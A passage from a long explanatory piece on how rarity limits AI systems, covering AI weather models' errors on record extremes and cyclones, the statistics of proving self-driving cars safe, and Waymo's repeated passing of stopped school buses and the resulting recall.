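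The AI forecasts were too cool in record heat, too warm in record cold and too weak in record wind. Zhang and colleagues found that these errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. A model that could never forecast a temperature above the old record would be at least two degrees too low when the temperature beat the record by two degrees, and at least five too low when it beat the record by five. The AI models behaved as if they had a weaker form of this limit. HRES slightly underestimated heat and wind records, and its errors on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

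The AI models also forecast too few record-breaking events and tended to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. A forecasting service that ran several of them to check one another would therefore get less protection than if their errors were independent.

Choosing test cases by the weather that occurred can favour a model that forecasts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where GraphCast and HRES had both forecast a record, and HRES was still more accurate. HRES was also more accurate when they scored both models against ECMWF's own estimates of the weather, even though this version of GraphCast had trained on those estimates for the test year.

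### Why training on average error favours ordinary weather

These AI models train to make the average squared error small. If a is the forecast and Y the temperature that may follow today's weather, the expected squared error is

E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − a)²

The forecast cannot change Var(Y), the natural spread of Y, so the best choice is a = E[Y], the average of Y's possible values, weighted by their probabilities.

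Suppose that next week has a 90% chance of reaching 35°C and a 10% chance of reaching 45°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 36°C, with an error of 9. Forecasting 45°C would raise that error to 90. Even a model that has learned the odds perfectly will therefore forecast 36°C, and will be nine degrees too low whenever the temperature reaches 45°C.

Uncertainty about a storm's location has a similar effect. If winds of 60 metres per second are equally likely to strike either of two towns and the other will be calm, a forecast of 60 for one town and 0 for the other is perfect half the time and wrong in both towns the other half. Its expected squared error, summed over the two towns, is 3,600. A forecast of 30 for both towns has an error of only 1,800, although that outcome is impossible. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe this double penalty as a reason AI forecasts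 look too smooth.

Averaging explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but it doesn't fully explain their larger errors on record days. A physics-based model forecasts one possible future instead of an average. If it had no better information than the AI model in the heatwave example, it would forecast 45°C one time in ten, mostly in the wrong weeks. In the weeks that did reach 45°C, its forecasts would also average 36°C, and its mean squared error would be 90, compared with 81 for the AI model. So HRES probably had better information about the record days. It could instead have forecast extremes too readily, but the test on jointly forecast records makes that less likely.

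The rarity of cyclones adds to the problem. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that cyclones cover about 0.5% of the points in global climate simulations, so even large errors there barely raise the average error. Developers can give those points more weight in the loss, but this doesn't help with storms that aren't in the data. Every network in the deletion experiment had the same loss, so the difference between them came from which storms they were trained on.

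### Models that forecast a range of outcomes

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that together should show how likely each outcome is. Some train on a score called the CRPS. For one quantity it is

E|X − y| − ½ · E|X − X′|

where y is what happened and X and X′ are two forecasts drawn independently from the ensemble. The second term rewards spread. With the same odds of 35°C and 45°C, always forecasting 35°C gives an average score of 1.0, while an ensemble with one forecast in ten at 45°C gets 0.9, and lower is better. The model no longer gains by leaving the extreme out.

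Zhang and colleagues thought probabilistic AI models would probably have similar trouble with records, since they train on the same history. But in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that AI ensembles clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for extreme heat over land, including records, in all regions and at all forecast ranges tested. The AI ensembles also missed fewer records. Checks against weather station measurements gave the same result. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues attribute many of the reported weaknesses of AI models to unsuitable comparisons between single forecasts that aim at different quantities. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models too.

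This is strong evidence that the 2020 results don't show a permanent limit of AI forecasting, at least for heat. It doesn't overturn the deletion experiment, however. A temperature can be a record for Siberia in May and ordinary for Spain in July, so a model may be able to transfer what it learned elsewhere. Sun and colleagues had removed the strong storms from the entire tropics, so their model had none from another tropical region to learn from.

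For cyclones, the evidence is more mixed. Chalumeau and colleagues tested three AI ensembles on 178 storms. In 2025, the best, FGN, assigned a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble to the storm's actual position for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data to compare. But a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. FGN and another AI model, GenCast, tended to underestimate peak winds, while the average error of ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10%. The spread of the AI ensembles also remained unreliable.

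Part of the wind error may come from the training data. ERA5 understates the strongest winds in cyclones, and the two AI models' storms remained close to ERA5 in strength even after further training on stronger storms. Because the labels for these winds are consistently too low, training on more years of ERA5 would repeat the error.

Rarity alone does not predict failure. In *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts of the paths of 104 typhoons. Pangu-Weather's average error was 13.5% smaller than that of ECMWF's physics-based model for the 83 ordinary typhoons, but 9.4% larger for the 14 that turned suddenly. For the seven that looped, the rarest group, it was 32.9% smaller. These differences are uncertain because there were so few unusual storms, but they suggest that the mechanism behind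 a storm's path matters as well as the number of examples.

### Rainfall from storms left out of training

The most direct challenge to the deletion result comes from StormGen, a rainfall generator that takes the first hours of a storm and produces many possible continuations. Tsao and colleagues trained it on hourly maps of southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024, withholding the 96 stretches of rain with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then had StormGen generate 32 continuations for each withheld storm. For a typical one, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. This share did not fall steadily as the storms became more severe.

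For Hurricane Harvey, StormGen started with one hour of rainfall data from around the time of landfall and generated 64 continuations. Their median over two Houston watersheds was 268 mm of rain in the next 24 hours, about 60% more than the 168 mm in the reference data. FourCastNet's storms, by contrast, had been too weak.

StormGen had an easier task, however, because its users specify the kind of storm they want. In this experiment, they requested an extreme storm, using a description drawn from the storms that remained in the training data. FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme. The results show that a network can produce rainfall beyond its training examples, but they don't show that it can predict when such rainfall will occur.

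### Adding storms that never happened

One remedy is to run a physics-based model until it produces the missing storms and add these to the training data. This assumes that the model's extremes resemble real ones, much as developers who train self-driving cars in simulators assume that the simulations resemble real roads. Zhang and colleagues call the approach promising because FourCastNet forecast strong cyclones much better when its training data included some. But those cyclones were reconstructions of real storms, so the result shows that correct examples help but not whether simulated ones are correct.

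Simulation can also supply detail that is missing from ERA5. Kieu, Luong and Nguyen (2025), in *NWP-Based Deep Learning for Tropical Cyclone Intensity Prediction*, point out that ERA5's grid is too coarse to show the core of a strong cyclone, where the eye may be only 30 to 50 km in radius. They used a physics-based model with a 2 km grid to make 14,400 snapshots for training. The snapshots came from ten simulated storms in identical surroundings, so they are much less varied than one would expect of so many. Between runs, they changed how the model treated clouds, radiation and turbulence, because no single treatment is accurate for every cyclone.

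Waiting for rare events to occur in a simulation takes a great deal of computing. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, reduced this computing by running 400 simulations side by side and using an AI model to predict which were likely to produce a heatwave. They duplicated the promising ones, stopped others and corrected the probabilities to account for this selection. The method gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, whereas 400 ordinary simulations did so only up to about once in 50 years. The AI model alone gave wrong frequencies even for heatwaves that occur every few decades. All these frequencies are for heatwaves in a simplified climate model, and the team did not test how well the model's rare events match real ones.

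Another remedy is to have a learned model create the extreme storms. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started from the weather two days before Hurricane Fiona reached Canada in 2022. Using a model that combines physics with a neural network, they adjusted the starting weather in small steps until the forecast storm struck the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012. The storm's pressure fell to 919 hPa, lower than Sandy's 940. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced a similar storm. The method depends on the model staying accurate for storms unlike those it trained on, which is in doubt. The model's grid was also too coarse to show the hurricane's core.

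Created storms also have no known frequency. Hakim and Agrawal cannot say how likely theirs is, and Tsao and colleagues warn that StormGen's storms need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate risk. Engineers can test a flood barrier against such storms but cannot use them to estimate how often it will fail.

### Running both kinds of model

Zhang and colleagues want weather services to keep running physics-based models alongside AI. The worst feature of the deletion experiment was the lack of any sign that the forecast was wrong, and a physics-based forecast of a much stronger storm would alert forecasters to such an error. This safeguard assumes that the two models seldom fail together, but they often start from the same estimate of the current weather, so an error there can mislead both. Forecasters also need a rule for when the models disagree. If they always issue a warning when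 either model predicts a disaster, they will miss fewer storms but raise more false alarms, and people may stop acting on the warnings.

Forecasters can also combine AI and physics-based models. In the hybrids that McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe, an AI model forecasts the large-scale weather, and a physics-based model stays close to that forecast while computing the local detail and extremes. This division suits AI's strengths, since Chalumeau and colleagues found that AI did best on storm paths and worst on peak winds. The hybrid still depends on the AI model getting the large-scale weather right, and the sudden-turning typhoons show that a storm's path can also depend on its inner structure.

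## Self-driving cars: how many miles would prove them safe

A carmaker can collect more data by putting more cars on the road, whereas weather services have to wait for strong hurricanes. But fatal crashes are so rare that measuring their rate still takes an enormous number of miles. Engineers had encountered the same problem in aircraft software by the early 1990s.

### Two warnings from 1993

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight-control program that may fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just meets this requirement fails about once every 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, thought that test budgets rarely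 allowed for more than ten copies.

In practice, testers fix each bug they find, so the program improves during testing. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends it to predict how often the final version will fail. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. At that rate, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

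*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so programmers remove them first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated running time to the next failure rose from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. Total testing time rose from 6,380 units to 74,364, so nearly twelve times as much testing made the system less than four times as reliable. The paper also cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

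Both papers were about software that people had written line by line. They argued that testing could not show such software to be safe enough, but did not claim that it must be unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that a reliability figure holds for a program in one environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it into a figure for another. This warning applies equally to learned software.

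Self-driving cars have an easier target than aircraft if they only have to match human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, roughly 270 times the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli would have classed that rate as "moderate reliability".

### The RAND calculation

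*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how much test driving even this target would take. It assumes a fleet of 100 self-driving cars that run nonstop at an average of 25 miles per hour, covering about 22 million miles a year.

They began with the most favourable case, in which the cars kill nobody. By the rule of three, the fleet must drive

3 / (1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles

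to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human one. This would take 12.5 years. A good car could easily fail such a test, however. If the cars were half as deadly as human drivers, they would still have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

Estimating the death rate takes longer than bounding it. If the fleet has x deaths, chance alone shifts that count by about √x. The 95% margin of error is then 1.96·√x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. For a margin of 20%, x must be (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count, which would take 400 years.

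Kalra and Paddock then asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were safer than people. If λ_h is the human death rate and λ_c the car's, the distance is

n = λ_c · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ_h − λ_c))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of approving a car that is no safer than a human driver to 5%. The 0.842 gives a safer car an 80% chance of passing. If the car is 20% safer, n is about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. If it is only 5% safer, n is 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years.

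Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so the same calculations give more practical distances.

| Purpose of the test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no events, that the rate is at most the human one | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
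| Show that a car 20% safer than people is safer | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them. Even their figures are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as known and constant. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so by the end of a test lasting centuries, the rate used for comparison would be long out of date.

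A large improvement is much easier to demonstrate than a small one. Suppose a car causes 80% fewer deaths than human drivers. The formula above is unreliable when it predicts only one or two deaths, but an exact count still works. Two deaths or fewer in 580 million miles would show that the car was safer than people, and the car would have about an 87% chance of meeting that standard. The imaginary fleet would need 26 years instead of 500.

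### Why rarity slows learning too

If an event has probability p per mile, a fleet that drives n miles can expect np events, give or take √(np). The relative error of the estimated rate is therefore

√(np) / (np) = 1/√(np)

Estimating an event's rate with an error of 10% takes 100 events. If the event has probability p per mile, collecting k examples takes about k/p miles. At the death rate for human driving, a training set of 1,000 deaths would take 92 billion miles.

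A similar formula applies to training. The algorithm averages over a batch of examples to decide how to shift the network's adjustable numbers. Suppose that one example in a million shows a child running out from behind a bus, and that only these examples teach the network to handle it. With n examples in each batch, the relative error of that part of the shift is again about 1/√(np). If a batch holds 1,000 examples, 999 batches in 1,000 contain no such child, and a batch that does contain one shifts the numbers far more than the long-run average. The engineers Henry Liu and Shuo Feng call this difficulty the curse of rarity. It gets worse as the car improves, because developers have fewer failures to learn from.

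Developers can show the network its few examples more often, but repeating ten recordings 1,000 times adds no new examples, and the network may learn the particular buses and streets in those recordings.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, raises the further problem that the danger may come from a great many hazards that are each very rare. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of hazard and a car meets each kind once in a billion miles, so that it meets some hazard every 100,000 miles. After 270 million miles, the fleet has had about 2,700 encounters but has met only 2,400 of the 10,000 kinds. If the developers fix all of those perfectly, they remove only 24% of the danger. If the same number of encounters had come from ten kinds of hazard, the fleet would have met each kind about 270 times, and the developers could have fixed them all.

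The number of hazards that a fleet has met exactly once gives some indication of how many it has yet to meet. In the first example, these hazards account for about 2,060 of the 2,700 encounters, or 76%. The chance that the next encounter will involve a hazard new to the fleet is therefore also roughly 76%.

An unfamiliar hazard doesn't always cause a failure. A car that brakes for any large object in its lane doesn't need separate training examples of sofas and mattresses. Developers rely on this kind of generalization, but they have reason to test it, because it failed in the bear detector that relied on snow and in the forecasts that underestimated the strength of storms.

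Some examples would be missing however far the cars drove. Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 people who work with AI data, more than half of them in the car industry. One, who manages a product for analysing vehicle fleets, said that the most severe crashes destroy the equipment that should record them. The manager's team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the worst 10%, which by this account include 95% of the fatal ones. These figures are one person's description, not a measurement. The loss would matter more for training than for counting deaths, because the police record a death even if the car's data are gone.

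### What 270 million driverless miles show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, almost always with a trained person ready to take over. That project became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. In September 2026, Waymo reported more than 270 million driverless miles through June, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

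In an earlier update, when its total stood at 170 million miles, Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week. That is about nine times the pace of RAND's hypothetical fleet, but if Waymo's death rate equaled that of human drivers, it would still need about 42 years at that pace to estimate its rate to within 20%.

Waymo's most detailed published comparison covers the 220.6 million miles it had driven by March 2026. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published rates and mileage.

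| Crashes involving | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate per million miles | Reduction | Crashes expected of humans / Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.91 | 0.71 | 82% | 863 / 156 |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 1.68 | 0.30 | 82% | 371 / 66 |
| A serious injury or death | 0.23 | 0.01 | 94% | 50 / 3 |

Three months and some 50 million miles later, the reductions were 82% for any injury and 95% for serious injury or death.

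The human crash rates need as much scrutiny as Waymo's. Waymo took them from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the areas where it operates. It counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. Human crash rates also vary by district, so Waymo gave most weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. Using local rates matters because human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix.

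Because people do not report every crash to the police, Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported. It made no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 73%, instead of 82%. People also crash more often late at night, but Waymo has no mileage figures by time of day to adjust for this. Its benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars, so it can show whether Waymo's cars improve on present traffic, but not whether they drive better than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

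The cars have driven more than enough miles to show a reduction in injury crashes. They had 156 such crashes, so the relative error is about 1/√156, or 8%, which is far too small to explain an 82% reduction. The evidence on serious crashes is also strong, even though there were only three. If chance made that number unusually low, the long-run average for the same distance could be as high as about nine, which is still 82% below the human figure of 50.

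The evidence from individual cities is weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Austin and Atlanta, but over the same distance, human drivers would have had fewer than three such crashes in Austin and just over one in Atlanta. A car only as safe as a human driver would have about a 7% chance of having no serious crashes in Austin and a 29% chance in Atlanta.

The average also combines types of crash with different results. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had 340. They had 73 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 139 for human drivers. For head-on crashes that set off an airbag, the figures were 8 and 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

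There are still too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 270 million miles. Even with no deaths, 270 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million, and a single death would raise that minimum to about 435 million. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it can't be used to compare deaths alone. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, because it includes freeways, country roads, lorries and motorcycles. A proper comparison would need a local death rate, which would be based on fewer deaths.

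This record is far better evidence than anyone had in 2016, and the researchers behind it have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals. But the record applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. None of the five cities gets much snow. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon begin driverless trips in Denver, which gets a lot of snow.

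### Why a software update weakens the record

Waymo's 270 million miles come from a series of related systems, because developers keep changing the software and, in 2026, Waymo was also moving it to a new model of car. Passengers ride with the latest system, which accounts for only part of that record.

An update usually makes the software better, but the small chance that it makes things worse can dominate the risk. Suppose an update has a probability q of introducing a fault that kills once every 1/h miles. On average, it adds q·h to the death rate. If q is 1% and the fault would kill once in a million miles, then

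q·h = 0.01 × 10^-6 = 10^-8 deaths per mile

which is about the human death rate. A car that was far safer than people before the update could then be no safer than they are, as far as its developers know.

Driving with the new version gradually reduces this doubt. After 3 million miles without a death, the probability of such a fault falls from 1% to about 0.05%. If the fault would kill only once in 10 million miles, the same reduction takes 30 million miles, which Waymo drives in seven to eight weeks. By then the developers may have released another update. Littlewood and Strigini had already observed that a bad repair can do unlimited harm, and that the only apparent way to trust a repair is to run the software for a long time without seeing it cause a failure.

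The earlier miles still count as some evidence of safety if most of the software is unchanged and the developers test the changed part thoroughly. For conventional software, engineers can often tell which functions a change affects. Retraining a network can alter its response to any input, so it is harder to argue that the earlier miles still count. One engineer described a "pixel to torque" problem to Gopinath and colleagues, in which it is hard to tell whether the pixels, the training data or the network caused a car to act wrongly.

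Self-driving cars can also have a good overall safety record despite a specific fault that their developers have not yet fixed. Waymo's cars, for example, illegally passed stopped school buses.

### Counting evidence from before the road test

Bayesian statistics offers one way to need fewer miles, because it combines road results with what the developers had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose a car is either half as deadly as human drivers or twice as deadly. After n miles without a death, the odds that it is the safer kind have grown by a factor of

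exp((λ_twice − λ_half) · n)

where λ_twice and λ_half are the two death rates. If the odds start even, it takes 281 million miles to reach 99 to 1. If earlier evidence has already made them 9 to 1, it takes 147 million.

This reduction in miles is justified only if the earlier evidence is sound. If the developers assumed odds of 9 to 1 against the car being the deadly kind when the evidence justified only even odds, then after 147 million miles they would put the chance that it was the deadly kind at 1%, when it should be about 8%.

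At the other extreme, a developer might treat every possible death rate as equally likely at the start. After n miles without a death, the chance of driving another n without one is then

∫ n·e^(−λn) · e^(−λn) dλ = 1/2

with λ running from zero upwards. So a perfect record over 270 million miles would, by itself, give only an even chance of a perfect record over the next 270 million.

Developers would like to use simulators to gather evidence of safety before road testing. Passing a simulated test raises the odds that a car is safe only if a dangerous car is more likely to fail the test than a safe one. If the car's real weakness is glare from a low sun and the simulator renders sunlight poorly, safe and dangerous cars will both pass, and a billion simulated miles should leave those odds unchanged.

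### Near misses in place of crashes

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so developers could count those instead. They might record each time a car came within a second of hitting something, then calculate

crash rate = near-miss rate × chance that a near miss becomes a crash

The second factor is the main source of uncertainty. Developers know it roughly for human drivers, but a self-driving car may have fewer near misses than a human and handle each one worse, or the reverse.

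Waymo's own figures show how much such a factor can change. In the March comparison, about 6% of human drivers' injury crashes involved a serious injury or death, compared with about 2% of Waymo's. Applying the human share to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted nine serious crashes, but there were three. With so few crashes, the true size of the difference is uncertain, and for another car or another kind of crash the prediction could be too low.

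Engineers can also replay a near miss in a simulator with small changes, such as a wetter road or a cyclist who arrives half a second later, and count how often it ends in a crash. The simulator has to reproduce braking and tyre grip accurately. It also has to predict how the cyclist would react, which is harder because a person who sees a car coming may stop, swerve or freeze.

### Testing only the dangerous moments

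Most miles are uneventful and tell testers little about deaths. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in 100,000 miles, and testers stage nothing but dangerous cut-ins. If the car survives 3,000 of them, the rule of three puts its chance of a fatal failure below about one in 1,000 per cut-in. The death rate from cut-ins is then below

(1/100,000) × (1/1,000) = 10^-8 per mile

Testers would need 300 million miles of ordinary driving to show the same.

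Feng and colleagues published a method of this sort in 2023, in which the surrounding vehicles learn when a dangerous manoeuvre will reveal the most. Any such method makes danger more common than it really is, and corrects for this by multiplying each test result by how often the situation occurs on real roads divided by how often it occurs in the test. If dangerous cut-ins are really three times as common as the testers think, the true limit on the death rate is three times as high. The simulator or test track must also include every important kind of danger, because a situation that never occurs in the test cannot contribute to the estimate.

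The real frequencies of driving conditions are also uncertain. In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) divide driving by weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed, with two options for each, which gives 32 combinations. Their method uses limited observations to estimate how often each combination occurs, then gives a range for the distance between the test conditions and the real ones. A distance of 0.05 means that the share of any set of conditions differs by at most five percentage points between testing and real driving.

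Tests that cover 95% of real driving may still badly underestimate the death rate. Suppose they leave out icy roads at night, which make up the other 5%, and the car causes one death per million miles there. Those conditions alone add 5 × 10^-8 deaths per mile to the overall rate, more than four times the rate for human drivers.

Computing power used to limit simulated testing. In 1993, Butler and Finelli warned that flight software often could not run fast enough for accelerated tests, but a developer today can run many copies at once. At 25 miles per hour, 100,000 simulated cars would cover in about five months the 8.8 billion miles that would take the RAND fleet 400 years. The developer still has to judge whether the car behaved correctly in each test, and whether the simulated roads are realistic enough for the miles to count.

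### Generated roads

Older simulators draw scenes from rules that programmers wrote. A world model is a network that learns from recordings how scenes look and develop, and then generates new ones. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as learned simulators in which a car can practise handling hazards before it meets them. It also describes how Waymo uses another model, the Critic, to pick out poor driving from over 100 million miles and feeds those cases into a simulator, where the driving software practises on them. In 2026 Waymo introduced its own world model to generate driving scenes.

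Generated scenes don't have to match reality as closely for training as for testing. A network can learn something useful from an artificial scene of a child behind a bus even if the scene is the wrong shade of grey and far more common in the training data than on real roads, and developers can check on real recordings whether it helped. Among the people Gopinath and colleagues interviewed, one already used artificial scenarios for rare cases, while another doubted whether scenes drawn by a neural network captured real conditions. A third pointed out that data generated from a few real samples cluster around those samples, so they add little variety to the dataset.

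Testers can estimate a death rate from generated scenes only if the car fails in them about as often as it would in the real scenes they represent. The generated images and laser-scanner readings must contain whatever confuses the car's real sensors, including dirt, glare and reflections. Other road users must respond believably to the car, even when it does something that no human driver in the recordings did. The world model must also produce dangerous events at the right frequency, or the testers must know how to correct for the error. This is hard because a world model learns from driving data with the same gaps as any other.

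Developers can partly check a simulation by comparing it with real driving on common events, such as hard braking or minor bumps, but they have too few real fatal crashes to check those the same way.

No amount of simulated driving removes this simulation gap. Let s be the rate of fatal failures that the simulator can reproduce, and u the rate of those it cannot. The real death rate is

λ = s + u

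A trillion simulated miles without a death would show that the death rate from situations the simulator covers is almost zero, but would give no evidence about the death rate from situations it leaves out. To put an upper bound on that second rate, developers need either real miles or a sound argument that the simulator leaves out nothing important. After 275 million real miles without a death, the second rate alone could still be as high as the death rate for human drivers.

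Kalra and Paddock expected some of this uncertainty to remain when the cars went on sale. They recommended starting with pilot studies and designing regulations to change as evidence came in. Most of the evidence on deaths would then come from public roads, where passengers and other road users would be at risk while the cars accumulated miles.

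## Waymo and school buses: collecting data after the failures

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. Waymo's cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, so the company can gather data on these encounters far faster than on fatal crashes. But its cars repeatedly passed stopped buses in the 2025–26 school year, even after Waymo changed its software to prevent this.

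### The August release and the November fix

In December 2025, Waymo gave its account of the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software has features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and deployed it widely in mid-September. With this version, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

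In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo detected this through its own monitoring. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule, and decided on a recall on 2 December. All 3,067 recalled vehicles already had the new software, so none had to return to a workshop.

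Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles provided no evidence about a fault introduced by the August software.

The fault behind the recall explains only some of the violations. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six incidents in that city since May, so the first probably came well before the August release. NHTSA opened an investigation after one Atlanta case, also on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped on a side street to the right of the bus, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. Waymo told Reuters, in a statement quoted by The Autopian, that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. If so, that car lacked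 information about the signals, whereas the fault in the recall could affect a car that had already yielded to the bus.

### Violations after the fix

The best record comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024. By 20 November 2025, the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars that school year. Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that five of these came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that the updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. The later violations are stronger evidence. The district had recorded its 20th by 1 December and its 24th by mid-January.

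The fix may still have helped. Up to 20 November, Waymo's cars averaged 1.5 violations a week in Austin, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). At that rate, the expected number for the next eight weeks was 12, but there were five. Five or fewer would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But if three of those weeks were holidays, the expected number falls to 7.5, and five or fewer would occur by chance 24% of the time.

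On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the earlier remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The November software therefore did not end the problem, though it may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about nine weeks, and schools were open for more than twice as long between the fix and the query, so most incidents would have come after the fix even if it had halved the weekly rate. Waymo was also driving more miles.

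Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If citations reliably count violations, this is good evidence of improvement, because some 20 school weeks without one would be almost impossible by chance at the earlier rate of five every eight weeks. But citations may miss violations, since the first event in Waymo's own chronology led to no citation and a bus without a camera may leave no record. Philip Koopman argues from this that the known cases are probably a small part of the total, and in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* he expects the same behaviour where buses have no enforcement cameras.

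Waymo has recordings from its own cars, but it needs a reliable way to pick out the failures. If a car fails to recognise that a bus's signals are on, software that relies on the same recognition system will classify the encounter as harmless. The cameras on Austin's buses provided a separate check.

### Seven buses in a car park

In early December 2025, the Austin district offered Waymo its buses and a car park. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours. Ekbatani describes the session as a test of Waymo's software, while WIRED reported in March 2026 that Waymo used the session to record the buses' lights and stop arms. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said his staff had complied with every request. He said Waymo's cars committed "another two or three violations" after the session.

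A session like this produces some kinds of data efficiently. Someone on the bus can turn the lights on and off on request, so every recording has a correct label, and no child has to stand in the road. Suppose Waymo wanted to record each of the seven buses in three states (signals off, lights flashing, lights flashing with the arm out), from eight angles and four distances. That makes 672 combinations, and two cars working for four hours would have about 43 seconds for each.

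Conditions on the street are much harder to stage. The 672 combinations become 43,008 after adding four lighting conditions, four possible lanes for the car, children present or absent, and another vehicle in the way or not. Many street conditions also change from second to second. A stop arm may begin to move when the car is already close, or a child may step out from behind the bus after the last vehicle has passed. A team can rehearse some of these situations with actors and extra cars, but it has to choose which ones.

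Recordings of a school bus standing alone in a car park would not contain the traffic that surrounded a Waymo violation on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A bus had stopped in the right-hand lane of an undivided Austin road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed between the Waymo car and the bus, in the lane beside the bus, where they could briefly have hidden the stop arms. A fourth passed in the lane on the other side of the Waymo car.

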